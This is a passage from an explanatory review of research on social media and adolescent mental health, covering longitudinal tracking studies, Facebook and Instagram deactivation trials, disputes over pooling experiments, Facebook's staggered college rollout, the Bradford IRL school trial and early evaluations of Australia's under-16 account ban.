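|---|---|---|---|
| Nagata and colleagues, last two intervals | −0.01 | 0.07, 0.09 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Cheng and colleagues, girls | 0.27 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Cheng and colleagues, boys | 0.12 | −0.03, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.03 |
| Orben and colleagues, life satisfaction | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

The Manchester girls who generally used social media more tended to be more distressed, but unusually heavy use in one year did not predict more distress the next. The American children showed the opposite pattern. The analyses that Orben's team considered best showed small effects in both directions for girls.

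Age may explain part of the difference. The American children were just starting to use social media, and their average use rose from about 7 minutes a day to 73 over the study, whereas many of the Manchester pupils already used it for hours a day. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, the Melbourne study that followed 1,195 adolescents, estimated that the risks were greatest at 12 and 13. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), by Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues, also links social media use to subsequent life satisfaction only at certain ages.

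The Manchester pupils rated their own symptoms, while caregivers rated the American children's. Haidt and Twenge had objected that the 2019 survey analysis gave too much weight to parents' answers, but the best longitudinal evidence for Haidt's side relies on such answers.

Even if the researchers had found the same result, they might have disagreed about whether it mattered. Nagata and colleagues call a path of 0.07 "medium" because it is about the midpoint of published cross-lagged effects, so the label means typical of the literature, not moderately harmful. On their depression scale, where the SD was a little over 2 points, it comes to less than a fifth of a point. Cheng and colleagues used the same benchmarks but treated effects below 0.10 as probably not meaningful, so they would have discounted the American result if they had found it in Manchester.

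Haidt and Rausch describe the longitudinal evidence as clear and consistent. They mention the Manchester study in an endnote, explaining that it appeared during final editing and that they have asked for the data. It is hard to call the evidence consistent when that study, the largest of these, did not find that social media use predicted later distress. The study doesn't support Odgers's account either, since distress did not predict later use.

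### Why a within-person result is not proof of cause

The random-intercept model removes the influence of things that stay the same, but not things that change. Suppose a girl's parents separate in September. She starts spending more time on her phone right away, and her mood sinks slowly over the following year. Because her use rose before her depression did, the harm caused by the separation would appear in the model as an effect of social media. Nagata and colleagues controlled for family conflict, but a single score for each family would not capture a separation two years later.

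The Manchester girls tended to be more distressed than usual in years when they used social media more than usual, with correlations of 0.20, 0.09 and 0.04 over the three surveys. Yearly surveys are too far apart to show whether social media harmed the girls within days, distress led them to use it more, or something else, such as a bad month, caused both.

For the same reason, a null result does not show that social media is safe. If an evening of cruel comments makes a girl miserable for a week, next autumn's questionnaire will miss it. The model can also hide slow harm. A girl who began heavy use at 10 and became steadily more depressed might have a high usual level of both by the first survey at 12, and the model would count that as a stable difference between her and other girls. Haidt could therefore argue that some of the 0.27 link in Manchester reflects harm done before the first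 survey. The data are equally compatible with that explanation and with a lasting trait that causes both heavy use and depression.

### How far effects vary between teenagers

An average effect near zero could mean that social media affects almost nobody, or that it helps some teenagers and harms others. To test this, Ine Beyens, Patti Valkenburg and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam questioned 63 teenagers six times a day for a week and estimated a separate effect for each one. *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020) reported that 46% tended to feel better after browsing social media, 10% tended to feel worse, and 44% felt no different.

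A larger study by the same group, *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Self-Esteem* (2021), followed 387 teenagers for three weeks. For 88% of them, social media had little or no effect on self-esteem. The effect was positive for 4% and negative for 8%, and the strongest negative effect was only about −0.21.

Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. Eight per cent of a million teenagers is 80,000 people, but the harm was modest even in that group, and a rule that cut everyone's use would also affect those who felt better. The studies measured changes over hours, so they can't show whether the same 8% went on to become depressed. They also didn't randomly assign use, so the effect measured for a teenager may partly reflect what she was doing when she picked up her phone.

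More recent work has looked for what makes some teenagers more vulnerable. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, a June 2026 diary study of 200 young adolescents, found that depressive symptoms rose more in those whose mood reacted more strongly when they compared themselves with people who seemed better off. Time on social media did not predict the rise. *Navigating the adolescent digital playground* reports that the link in the ABCD cohort varied with children's self-control.

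### Errors in self-reported screen time

Nearly all these studies rely on teenagers' estimates of their own use. According to *Social media use, smoking expectancies, and nicotine experimentation in early adolescents*, self-reported screen time in the ABCD cohort had a correlation of 0.49 with the record from a phone-monitoring app. A 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use across studies of digital media.

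Random errors of this kind make a real association look smaller. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than error. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the true correlation between use and depression is 0.20, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for use and 0.8 for depression, the observed correlation will be 0.20 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.13.

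A reliability of 0.5 is plausible if the app measures a teenager's usual use about as imperfectly as her own estimate does. If the app were perfect, the reliability of her estimate would be only 0.49², or 0.24, and the observed correlation would fall to about 0.09.

Measurement error affects within-person models more. Suppose that half the variation in reported use is error, 30% is lasting differences between teenagers, and 20% is real change from year to year. Removing the lasting differences leaves 70% of the original variation, and only 20 of those 70 percentage points are real change, so the reliability drops from 0.5 to 0.29. Some of the small paths in the table may therefore be underestimates.

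But errors can also inflate a link if they are not random. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, another analysis of ABCD data, found an association of 0.15 between scores on a social media addiction questionnaire and teenagers' own estimates of their use over the past year, but only 0.06 between those scores and the phone's record. Teenagers who worry about their use may overestimate their hours, which would inflate the first association. The association between use and disruptive behaviour, however, was about the same for the year's estimate (0.06) and the phone's record (0.07). So researchers can't correct for error by scaling up every self-report result.

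### What tracking could decide

The tracking studies are good enough to reject the broadest version of each claim. Odgers's account cannot explain every link over time, because the American children's social media use predicted later symptoms but their symptoms did not predict later use. The Manchester study was large enough to detect a path of 0.07 among girls and found none, so Haidt and Rausch's account cannot apply to every group of teenagers. More frequent surveys, using phone records instead of teenagers' own estimates, could narrow the disagreement about timing.

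These models could not settle whether social media caused the historical trends in teenagers' mental health. If Instagram raised unhappiness scores across a whole school year, including among light users, the models would remove that shared rise because they compare each teenager with the average for that survey. They would do this before estimating any path between social media use and unhappiness.

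These panel studies also could not show that extra hours on social media caused a lower mood, and panel studies of chatbot users have the same weakness. In all of them, the teenagers chose how much to use the product, often for reasons connected with how they felt. To test whether use affects mood, researchers need use to change for some reason other than the teenagers' own choice.

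## Experiments that took people off social media

Researchers can change people's social media use for a reason unrelated to their mood by paying them to stop. In a deactivation trial, they recruit people who already use a platform, pay a randomly chosen group to stay off it for some weeks, and compare the two groups' answers to the same questions about mood.

### Paying people to deactivate

The best-known early trial, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Adverts reached 1.9 million users, and the researchers randomly assigned 2,897 of them. Those who deactivated spent less time online and more time with family and friends, but also more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views and reported higher well-being. They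 also used Facebook less after the trial.

Two of the same economists, Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow, then led a trial about 20 times as large, before the 2020 presidential election. They and their colleagues describe it in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). Meta, which owns both platforms, took part, but the outside academics were unpaid and had the final say over the analysis and the text.

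Researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27% were offered $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest, the control group, were offered $25 to stay off it for the first week only. After the election, everyone rated how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The control group's week off fell before those four weeks, so the ratings compare people who had left the platform with people using it normally.

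Giving up Facebook improved a combined index of the three ratings by 0.060 SD, and giving up Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. Only the Facebook result met the researchers' preset standard, which corrected for testing 61 outcomes. Averaged over both platforms and all three ratings, the improvement was equivalent to 3.8% of people answering "often" instead of "sometimes" when asked how much of the time they felt happy. Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 SD, so deactivating Facebook had about 22% of that effect and deactivating Instagram about 15%.

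These figures are already adjusted for people who logged back on. In the Facebook trial, the paid group cut the share of days on which they used the platform by about 87%, relative to the control group. The two groups' moods differed by roughly 0.052 SD, and dividing that by 0.87 gives an estimated effect of 0.060 SD for staying off completely.

About a quarter of the participants also let the researchers record which apps they used. People who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and moved all of that time to other apps. People who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it, but their total phone use fell by only 9 minutes. The Instagram result therefore compares Instagram with other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube, and is weak evidence about the effect of spending time offline. The 20-minute reduction was also small compared with the control group's average of 126 minutes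 a day on all social media. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if the teenagers Haidt and Rausch worry about, who spend five hours a day on social media, gave it up.

Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had never run an experiment, once by comparing different users and once by following the same people over time. The estimates from both methods differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions, and sometimes had the wrong sign. Surveys and tracking studies of teenagers could have the same problem, although findings from adults in an election season may not apply to 12-year-olds in Manchester.

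### Asking people to cut down

Other researchers have asked people to use social media less instead of giving it up. Davis and Goldfield (2025), in *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out*, recruited 220 people aged 17 to 25 who used social media for at least two hours a day and had at least two symptoms of depression or anxiety. Haidt and Rausch describe the participants as American, but Dolan (2024), in *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues*, reports that they were psychology students at a Canadian university.

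In one experiment, participants used social media normally for a week. Then one group carried on while the other tried to keep to an hour a day for three weeks. Both groups sent in daily screenshots of their screen time. The second group cut back considerably, though many missed the target. Their depression scores fell by an average of 2.36 points on a ten-question scale and their anxiety scores by 2.35 points on a seven-question scale, and they slept about half an hour longer.

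Four later studies found no similar benefits from a time limit. Andrea Howard, a psychologist at Carleton University, where Davis also works, led this replication of an influential 2018 trial by Melissa Hunt, in which students limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to ten minutes each a day. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* reports that the first three studies recruited 644 iPhone users under 30 and generally set a limit of 30 minutes a day. Of the 346 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10% kept to 30 minutes in even one week. In the fourth study, of 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders, but more than half still didn't meet it on any of the 21 days. Well-being did not differ between the groups in any of the four studies.

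Hardly anyone in Howard's studies cut down on social media, so the studies are good evidence that telling young adults to cut down does not work, but poor evidence about what happens to people who do. Davis's students did cut down, but they received daily reminders just as Howard's participants did, so reminders alone don't explain the difference. Davis's students were distressed and open to cutting back from the outset, whereas Howard says her findings apply to people with no particular motivation to change.

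### The dispute over pooling the trials

There are many small trials, so much of the argument has been about how to average them. In 2024 Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of *d* = 0.088 (95% confidence interval −0.018 to 0.197). Here *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and a positive number means that people did better with less social media. Ferguson concluded that the experiments "undermine causal claims" about the benefits of reducing social media time for adolescents.

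That conclusion was too strong even on his own figures. The interval includes zero, but it also includes 0.19, which Haidt and Rausch consider large enough to justify a change in policy, so the result does not undermine either side's claim.

Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson pooled experiments that should be analyzed separately. Some lasted a day or two and others several weeks, and several, they say, did not reduce social media use at all. They cite a re-analysis of his data in which breaks of under a week made people worse off (−0.175) and longer breaks made them better off (0.156). If the short experiments carried a fifth of the weight, the average would be 0.09, almost exactly Ferguson's result. The two sides could therefore agree on the result of every trial and still reach opposite conclusions. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues published their own re-analysis by length of break, *Social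 Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, in the same journal as Ferguson's paper.

Haidt and Rausch had made their case earlier in a three-part series in After Babel, *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. On the day the first part appeared, Jané (2024) criticized its statistics in *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"*, and also examined some of Ferguson's methods. In the second part, Haidt and Rausch acknowledged criticism that the re-analysis had averaged the trials without giving larger ones more weight. In the third, they alleged that Ferguson had made errors in effect sizes, sample sizes and the choice of studies.

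The average effect across trials depends heavily on how much weight each trial gets. One common method weights each trial in inverse proportion to the square of the width of its confidence interval. Allcott and Gentzkow's team found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week, with effects from 0.02 to 0.47 SD and a weighted average of 0.11. Those trials' intervals were on average 4.6 times as wide as the 2020 Facebook trial's, so a typical earlier trial would get about 1/21 of the Facebook trial's weight.

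The most favourable large synthesis is a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials by Burnell and colleagues, which Haidt and Rausch call one of the most rigorous. The results depend heavily on which trials and outcomes a researcher includes:

| Trials pooled | Outcome | Average effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson's 27 | Mixed | 0.088 |
| Ferguson's, under a week | Mixed | −0.175 |
| Ferguson's, over a week | Mixed | 0.156 |
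| Ferguson's, only those measuring symptoms such as depression and anxiety | Symptoms | 0.22 |
| Seven trials of a week or more without social media | Well-being | 0.11 |
| Burnell's 32 | Depression | 0.19 |
| Burnell's 32 | Anxiety | 0.28 |
| Burnell's 32 | Well-being | 0.22 |

Of the 16 trials in Burnell's set with a clear measure of depression, 14 found that it fell. If a break had no effect and each trial were equally likely to find a rise or a fall, 14 or more would find a fall only about twice in a thousand attempts. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but a bias shared by most of the trials could produce the same result. The 32 trials had 5,544 participants in total. More than five times as many people finished the 2020 election study, which found much smaller effects.

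### Splitting the trials after seeing the results

Anyone who splits a set of trials after seeing the results may find a pattern that arose by chance. The trials differ in length, platform, outcome, country, and the age and sex of the participants. If none of these differences affects the results and a researcher tests five independent splits at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten splits it is 40%. A researcher can also choose where to divide the trials by length, such as at two days, a week or a fortnight.

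Even if short and long trials really do differ in their results, their length may not be the cause. Each trial randomly assigned people to take a break or not, but the lengths of the trials were not randomly assigned, so short and long trials may differ in other ways. If the short ones more often measured momentary mood and the long ones more often measured depression, that could explain the difference in results.

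Haidt and Rausch have a reasonable defence. Haidt had been writing about depression and anxiety before Ferguson's paper came out, so they did not choose those outcomes because the results looked good. They also have a reason to expect poor results from short breaks, because people who have just given up a habit tend to be irritable and crave it. A good reason for a split makes it more credible, though such a reason is easier to find after seeing the results.

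The 2020 study tested a longer break than any of the seven earlier trials that Allcott's team compared it with, but found a smaller effect. This is evidence against the idea that longer breaks help more, but it is not decisive, because participants gave up only one platform and mostly moved to others. A better test would be a new trial that randomly assigned volunteers to breaks of two days, one week or four weeks and measured everyone's mood on the same schedule.

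### Expectation, volunteers and age

Nobody can give up Instagram without noticing. In a drug trial, the control group takes a dummy pill, but there is no dummy version of leaving a platform. A student who has read that social media causes depression may feel better because she expects to, or say so because she thinks the researchers hope for it. Both would push the estimate up. (Meta dismissed its own internal trial on similar grounds, blaming the "existing media narrative".)

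Even slight expectations of feeling better could produce a small effect. The average change in the 2020 study was equivalent to about one person in 26 moving up one step on a five-point scale. But Allcott and colleagues took precautions. Their control group also deactivated for a week, so everyone knew they were in a deactivation study, and the three questions about mood were part of a long survey about politics. Most smaller trials compared people taking a break with people who changed nothing, so expectations could more easily have affected their results.

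Among the 220 students, Davis had expected those who cut down on social media to worry more about missing out, but they worried less. At least on that measure, they weren't simply giving him the answer he expected, though they may have had expectations of their own.

The people who volunteer are also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to the 2020 study, 673,388 clicked on the invitation, and fewer than 0.2% of those invited ended up in the analysis. The researchers weighted the results to match Facebook's users on politics, education and other measured traits, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones. They also turned away anyone who wanted more than $25 a week to deactivate. Some of those people may have had the most to lose from quitting, perhaps because a support group or distant relatives were on the platform. Leaving them out would make quitting look better than it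 is for the average user. Others may have been the most compulsive users, with the most to gain. Leaving them out would have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which group was larger.

Hardly any participants were under 18. The 2020 study excluded minors, and Davis's youngest students were 17. Even Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, a blog post that defends the evidence for benefits against Ferguson, notes that the participants were usually young adults, often college students. Haidt and Rausch argue that puberty is a sensitive period, and that brief experiments on students could therefore greatly underestimate the harm of several years of heavy use at 11 or 13.

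The 2020 study gives that argument only partial support. Women aged 18 to 24 gained most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations, but on Facebook people over 35 gained more than younger users. The researchers had not planned either comparison, and the difference between the four age and sex groups on Instagram fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.062). Haidt and Rausch can't object to chance findings in their opponents' evidence and then rely on this one, which needs the same caution as the split by length.

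### Withdrawal, hysteresis and spillover

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that short trials can hide the benefits of quitting social media. It uses the example of smokers, who become irritable and gain weight in the first two weeks after they stop. A researcher who measured only those two weeks would conclude that smoking keeps people calm and slim. Amy Orben is a co-author, so the argument doesn't come only from people already convinced that social media is harmful.

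Either withdrawal or the loss of something good would explain why people feel worse after two days without social media. A student who can't see her friends' messages may be miserable because she craves the app or because she misses her friends, and she would report the same mood on the second day in either case. If the cause is craving, her mood should recover within weeks even if she finds no other way to keep in touch. A trial that measured mood only at the end couldn't distinguish the two explanations.

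Short trials can also overstate the benefits of leaving a platform. People may enjoy the first weeks as a break, and the gain may fade as the novelty wears off. Davis's trial had no follow-up after the three weeks, and Shores of Academia raises the question of whether the benefits would last for months.

A deeper problem is hysteresis, the failure of an effect to reverse when its cause is removed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing whether Duolingo, a language-learning app, teaches people anything by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would be almost as fluent afterward as before, and a careless researcher would conclude that the app had no effect. Similarly, if years on Instagram had made a girl depressed, three weeks away might not make her well.

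They also describe an experiment on X that seems to have shown this kind of asymmetry. The researchers detected an effect on people's political attitudes when they switched from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm, but not when they switched from the algorithm to a chronological feed. Because the experiment measured political attitudes, it doesn't establish that depression behaves the same way, but it does show that researchers shouldn't assume that removing something reverses the effects of exposure to it.

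Hysteresis can explain why a trial found no effect, but it is not evidence of harm. The Duolingo example is convincing because people already know that lessons teach vocabulary, whereas whether years of social media use caused the depression is still in dispute. We would expect a trial to find no improvement after three weeks if the harm were lasting, but also if there had never been any harm.

Trials can also miss spillover between friends. If a trial takes a girl off Instagram while her friends stay, its result includes the harm of being left out but not the benefit of having her friends move elsewhere with her. It would therefore underestimate the effect of everyone leaving.

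Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment in which a message that let users share that they had voted produced 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 more through spillover to users' friends. They recommend assigning whole networks of friends to the same condition, as technology companies already do when they test new features.

Spillover can also make quitting alone look better than quitting together. Someone who has left Instagram can still hear about a party from a friend who hasn't, so she gets a break from the app without missing the invitation. If all her friends left too, she could miss it unless the group found another way to share invitations.

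### Whether the usual bias is towards zero

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that hysteresis, feedback and spillover generally push estimates towards zero, so the near-zero effects in many trials may often be artefacts, though they accept that overestimates are possible. Their argument is strong against using a trial to judge what social media has done to a society over 15 years, but weaker as a general rule about the trials described here.

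The argument that these experiments underestimate the effect leaves out participants' expectations, the exclusion of people who would hate to quit, and the possibility that small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. All of these would tend to push the estimates up. The results are consistent with that: the seven earlier trials averaged 0.11 SD, while the much larger study, with a control group that also deactivated, found 0.060 and 0.041. The larger study had the best safeguards against expectation, which may be why its effects were smaller. But the smaller dose and the switch to other apps could also explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't settle how much upward bias there is.

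A bias towards zero can hide benefits as well as harms. A shy teenager who made her closest friends through Instagram will still have them after a three-week break, so the trial will miss that benefit.

Even with hysteresis, a trial can correctly measure the effect of the break itself. If three weeks off improved someone's mood by 0.05 SD, that is the effect of the break, however much damage earlier years had done. The mistake is to use that figure to estimate the earlier damage. Spillover raises a similar problem. Participants make up such a tiny share of a platform's users that few are likely to know each other, so the comparison between the groups is sound. The problem comes from using it to predict what would happen if a whole school quit.

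These trials measure well how much an adult volunteer's mood changes, on average, when she gives up or cuts down on a platform for some weeks, compared with carrying on as usual. Her friends stay on the platform, and she keeps her other apps. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that such an estimate can help a person decide whether to take a break, because everyone else would stay on the platform in her case too. Her expected gain is probably between the 0.04 SD of the Instagram trial and the 0.19 SD that Burnell's team found for depression. The lower end deserves more weight if she plans to give up only one app.

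## Facebook's arrival at colleges, a school trial and Australia's age limit

A student who gives up Facebook for a trial still has friends on it, so the trial can't show what happens when everyone's use changes together. To study that, researchers have examined Facebook's arrival at American colleges, planned a trial that limits social media for whole year groups in Bradford schools, and begun to evaluate Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. So far, only the college study has produced a clear estimate of an effect on mental health.

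### Facebook's arrival, college by college

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the public in September 2006. In between, it added colleges a few at a time, and students could join only with an email address from a college already added. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had an average of 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates, and in early 2006 the average user logged in six times a day.

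Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, treated this staggered start as a natural experiment. They worked out when 775 colleges gained access, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to show the newest colleges. They matched these dates to a national survey of students about symptoms such as hopelessness and exhaustion, and about treatment for depression. They used 17 rounds of the survey, from spring 2000 to spring 2008, with more than 430,000 responses in total.

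Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose Facebook reaches college A one autumn but doesn't reach college B until later, and that the share of students with depression changes as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Spring before | Spring after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A (Facebook arrives in between) | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| College B (no Facebook yet) | 15% | 17% | +2 points |

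In the second spring the colleges are 8 points apart, but they were already 5 points apart before Facebook. College A's rise of 5 points is also a misleading measure of Facebook's effect, since depression rose at college B too, perhaps because of a bad job market. Subtracting B's rise of 2 points from A's rise of 5 removes both problems and leaves 3 points as the estimated effect of Facebook.

The estimate is right only if the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. If depression at college A would have risen by 4 points anyway, Facebook's true effect would be only 1 point. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Facebook, so researchers have to test the assumption indirectly.

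### The size of the effect and the checks on it

Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.15). They calculate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 in every 100 students. The increase is about 22% of the effect earlier researchers found for losing a job. Depression and anxiety worsened most, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed.

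The economists checked for parallel trends in the semesters before Facebook arrived and found that mental health was not already worsening more at colleges about to get it than at other colleges. When they let each group of colleges follow its own straight-line trend, the estimate fell only slightly, to 0.077.

Another check compared students at the same college in the same survey round. In early spring 2006, for example, a Harvard first-year had been able to use Facebook for one full semester, and a final-year student for more than three. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health, even after the economists allowed for differences between year groups. Because the check compared students within each college, different trends across colleges can't explain this result.

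Facebook might also have made students more willing to admit to problems they already had. If so, they should have skipped fewer mental health questions, and perhaps reported more sexual assault and illegal drug use, which also carry a stigma. Braghieri and colleagues found neither change.

The researchers think the harm came from students comparing themselves with their classmates. The effect was larger for students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, and who could now see the parties they were missing. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their classmates drank, but not their beliefs about other drug use, which rarely appeared in photos and posts at the time.

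### How far the college result applies

The colleges that got Facebook early were larger, more selective and more often on the East Coast than those that got it later. Their students were wealthier but already had worse mental health. Difference-in-differences removes gaps like these if they stay constant over time, and the checks make different trends an unlikely explanation. Another cause is possible but hard to believe, because it would have had to reach colleges in roughly the same order as Facebook and affect students more the longer they had been enrolled.

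It is much less clear whether the result applies to TikTok or Instagram today. The Facebook of 2004 and 2005 had no algorithmic feed or phone app, and students mostly used it on a computer to look up each other's profiles. People spend far more of the day on today's products, which could make them more harmful. But if the harm came from students comparing themselves with classmates, a site made up almost entirely of classmates may have been worse in that respect than a feed of strangers' videos.

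The students were also adults. Haidt and Rausch expect younger teenagers to be more sensitive, but Braghieri and colleagues found weaker effects among younger students and first-years than among older ones. First-years had usually been on Facebook for less time, so this is poor evidence that being younger protects people. But the study also doesn't show that harm increases as age falls.

Braghieri and colleagues also estimated that Facebook accounted for 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. The share of students who had been severely depressed in the past year rose by about 12 percentage points over that period, and Facebook's arrival raised it by about 3 points. The calculation assumes that students went on using Facebook as much as in 2005, that its effect stayed the same, and that harm did not build up over time. Their own results cast doubt on the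 last assumption, since the effect grew with exposure. Even if the 24% is right, an effect that was complete by 2006 can't by itself explain why teenage depression rose sharply after 2012.

### Broadband as a stand-in for social media

Broadband also reached some places years before others, and economists have used the delay in much the same way. Most of their European results point towards harm, often for women and girls in particular:

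- In Italy, as Braghieri and colleagues note, Donati and others found that high-speed internet increased mental disorders among young adults.
- In Spain, Arenas-Arroyo and others found that the spread of fibre-optic broadband led to more hospital cases of mental and behavioural problems among adolescent girls, but not boys.
- In Germany, Golin found that broadband worsened women's mental health but not men's.
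- In England, McDool and others linked faster neighbourhood broadband to lower wellbeing among children, especially in how they felt about their appearance.

In the United States, Johnson and Persico found the opposite. Counties where more people gained access to broadband between 2000 and 2008 had fewer suicides, and residents reported better mental health. They attribute the fall in suicides mainly to economic improvement, since poverty and unemployment also fell.

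The American result shows why broadband is an imprecise proxy for social media use. Broadband brings Instagram into the house, but also online games, pornography, job adverts and remote work. If a girl's mother finds a job online while the girl spends her evenings comparing herself with models, a broadband study measures both effects combined. The American study also covers people of all ages in years when few of them used social media, so it doesn't contradict the findings about Spanish girls. These studies make it plausible that something online harmed some young women, but they can't establish which product was responsible.

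### A trial for whole year groups in Bradford

Researchers in Bradford have designed a trial called IRL ("in real life") that, unlike Facebook's rollout to colleges, assigns whole school year groups at random. Dan Lewer of the Born in Bradford health study leads it with Amy Orben. The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* describes it as the world's first major trial of reducing social media use among adolescents.

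According to *The IRL Trial* (2026), the trial's entry in the ISRCTN public register, the team plans to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15, in 30 to 36 year groups from 10 to 12 schools. Every school will have at least one year group with restricted app use and one without. In the restricted groups, an app on each pupil's phone will limit a set list of social media and browser apps to a total of one hour a day and block them between 9 pm and 7 am. Pupils in the other groups will install the same app, but it will only record their use.

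The restriction will last six weeks. The main outcome is the pupils' own rating of their anxiety, and the team will also measure depression, wellbeing, sleep and bullying. They plan to interview about 30 of the restricted pupils in the last week and again at six months.

Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial* scheduled tests of the methods for spring and summer 2026 and the full launch for that autumn. The register lists enrolment from 7 September 2026 to 31 March 2027, with the trial ending on 31 May 2027. There are no results yet.

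Assigning year groups deals with much of the spillover problem. If the app cuts off most of a 13-year-old's year group in the evening, the group chat may go quiet or move to the afternoon, and she can experience an evening when her friends are offline too.

Some spillover will remain because pupils have friends and siblings in other years, and some pupils in a restricted year may not take part. The recruitment target works out at 125 to 150 pupils per year group, but year groups of 200 are common in English secondary schools. The team says participants risk being left out of social events and bullied as a result.

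Assigning groups also makes the trial less precise. Pupils in the same year share teachers, exams and quarrels, so their anxiety scores resemble each other, and 136 pupils from one year provide less information than 136 pupils from all over the country. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

*m* is the number of pupils per group, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in anxiety that lies between groups rather than within them. Dividing the total number of pupils by the design effect gives the number of independently assigned pupils who would provide the same precision. The table uses 33 groups of about 136 pupils and three assumed values of *ρ*. The last column shows the smallest difference the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting.

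| *ρ* | Design effect | Equivalent number of pupils | Smallest detectable effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,500 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | 2.35 | About 1,900 | 0.13 |
| 0.03 | 5.05 | About 900 | 0.19 |

If only 3% of the variation lies between year groups, the school trial's effective sample size falls by four-fifths. The trial would probably still detect an effect as large as the 0.28 SD that Burnell's team found for anxiety, but would probably miss one like the 0.06 SD from the 2020 Facebook trial. Adjusting for each pupil's anxiety at the start and comparing year groups within the same school can recover some of the loss. Recruiting more year groups would help much more than recruiting more pupils from the same ones.

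Hardly anyone kept to the limit in Andrea Howard's studies, which spoiled them. This trial should avoid that problem because the app enforces the limit, although a pupil could carry on scrolling on a laptop. The trial is registered as blinded, but pupils will notice whether their phones lock them out at 9 pm, so their expectations could still affect how they rate their anxiety. And because the restricted pupils get both a time limit and a night-time curfew, a fall in anxiety could come from better sleep rather than from less time on Instagram. A headteacher deciding whether to adopt the whole package hardly needs to know which, but the distinction matters a good deal in the dispute about what social media does to teenagers.

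### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts. The law doesn't penalise children or parents, and it doesn't stop a child from watching videos without logging in.

The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, is evaluating the law with Stanford University's Social Media Lab and a panel of outside academics, as described in its *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026). Just before the law took effect, researchers surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16 and one parent of each. They will survey the same families up to four more times over two years, asking about sleep, self-esteem, distress, online harms, family conflict and time spent offline. With permission, they will also use phone records, school test results and data on medical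 treatment.

eSafety expects about half the families in its evaluation to drop out at each survey, leaving between 450 and 560 at the end. The researchers invited the families of 3,036 children to have the child's phone use recorded, but only 127 children were still taking part at the end of May 2026. Most of the evidence about use will therefore come from what children tell a government regulator, sometimes with a parent in the room.

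eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives the results at about three months, for 803 children aged 10 to 15 who answered both surveys:

| | Before the law | About three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

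Most children who kept an account did not need a sophisticated workaround. Half (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% said it had estimated their age wrongly, and 37.1% said they had listed their age as 16 or over. In a later update, eSafety noted some improvement but was still concerned about five platforms' compliance.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports much the same result from an independent University of Newcastle survey of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. More than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months, and between 15% and 19% of the adolescents reported using a fake account.

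Children's sleep, self-esteem, distress and wellbeing had not changed. Of the children, 65.4% said the law had made no difference to them, 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. Before the law took effect, 43.8% had expected a negative effect and 19.3% a positive one.

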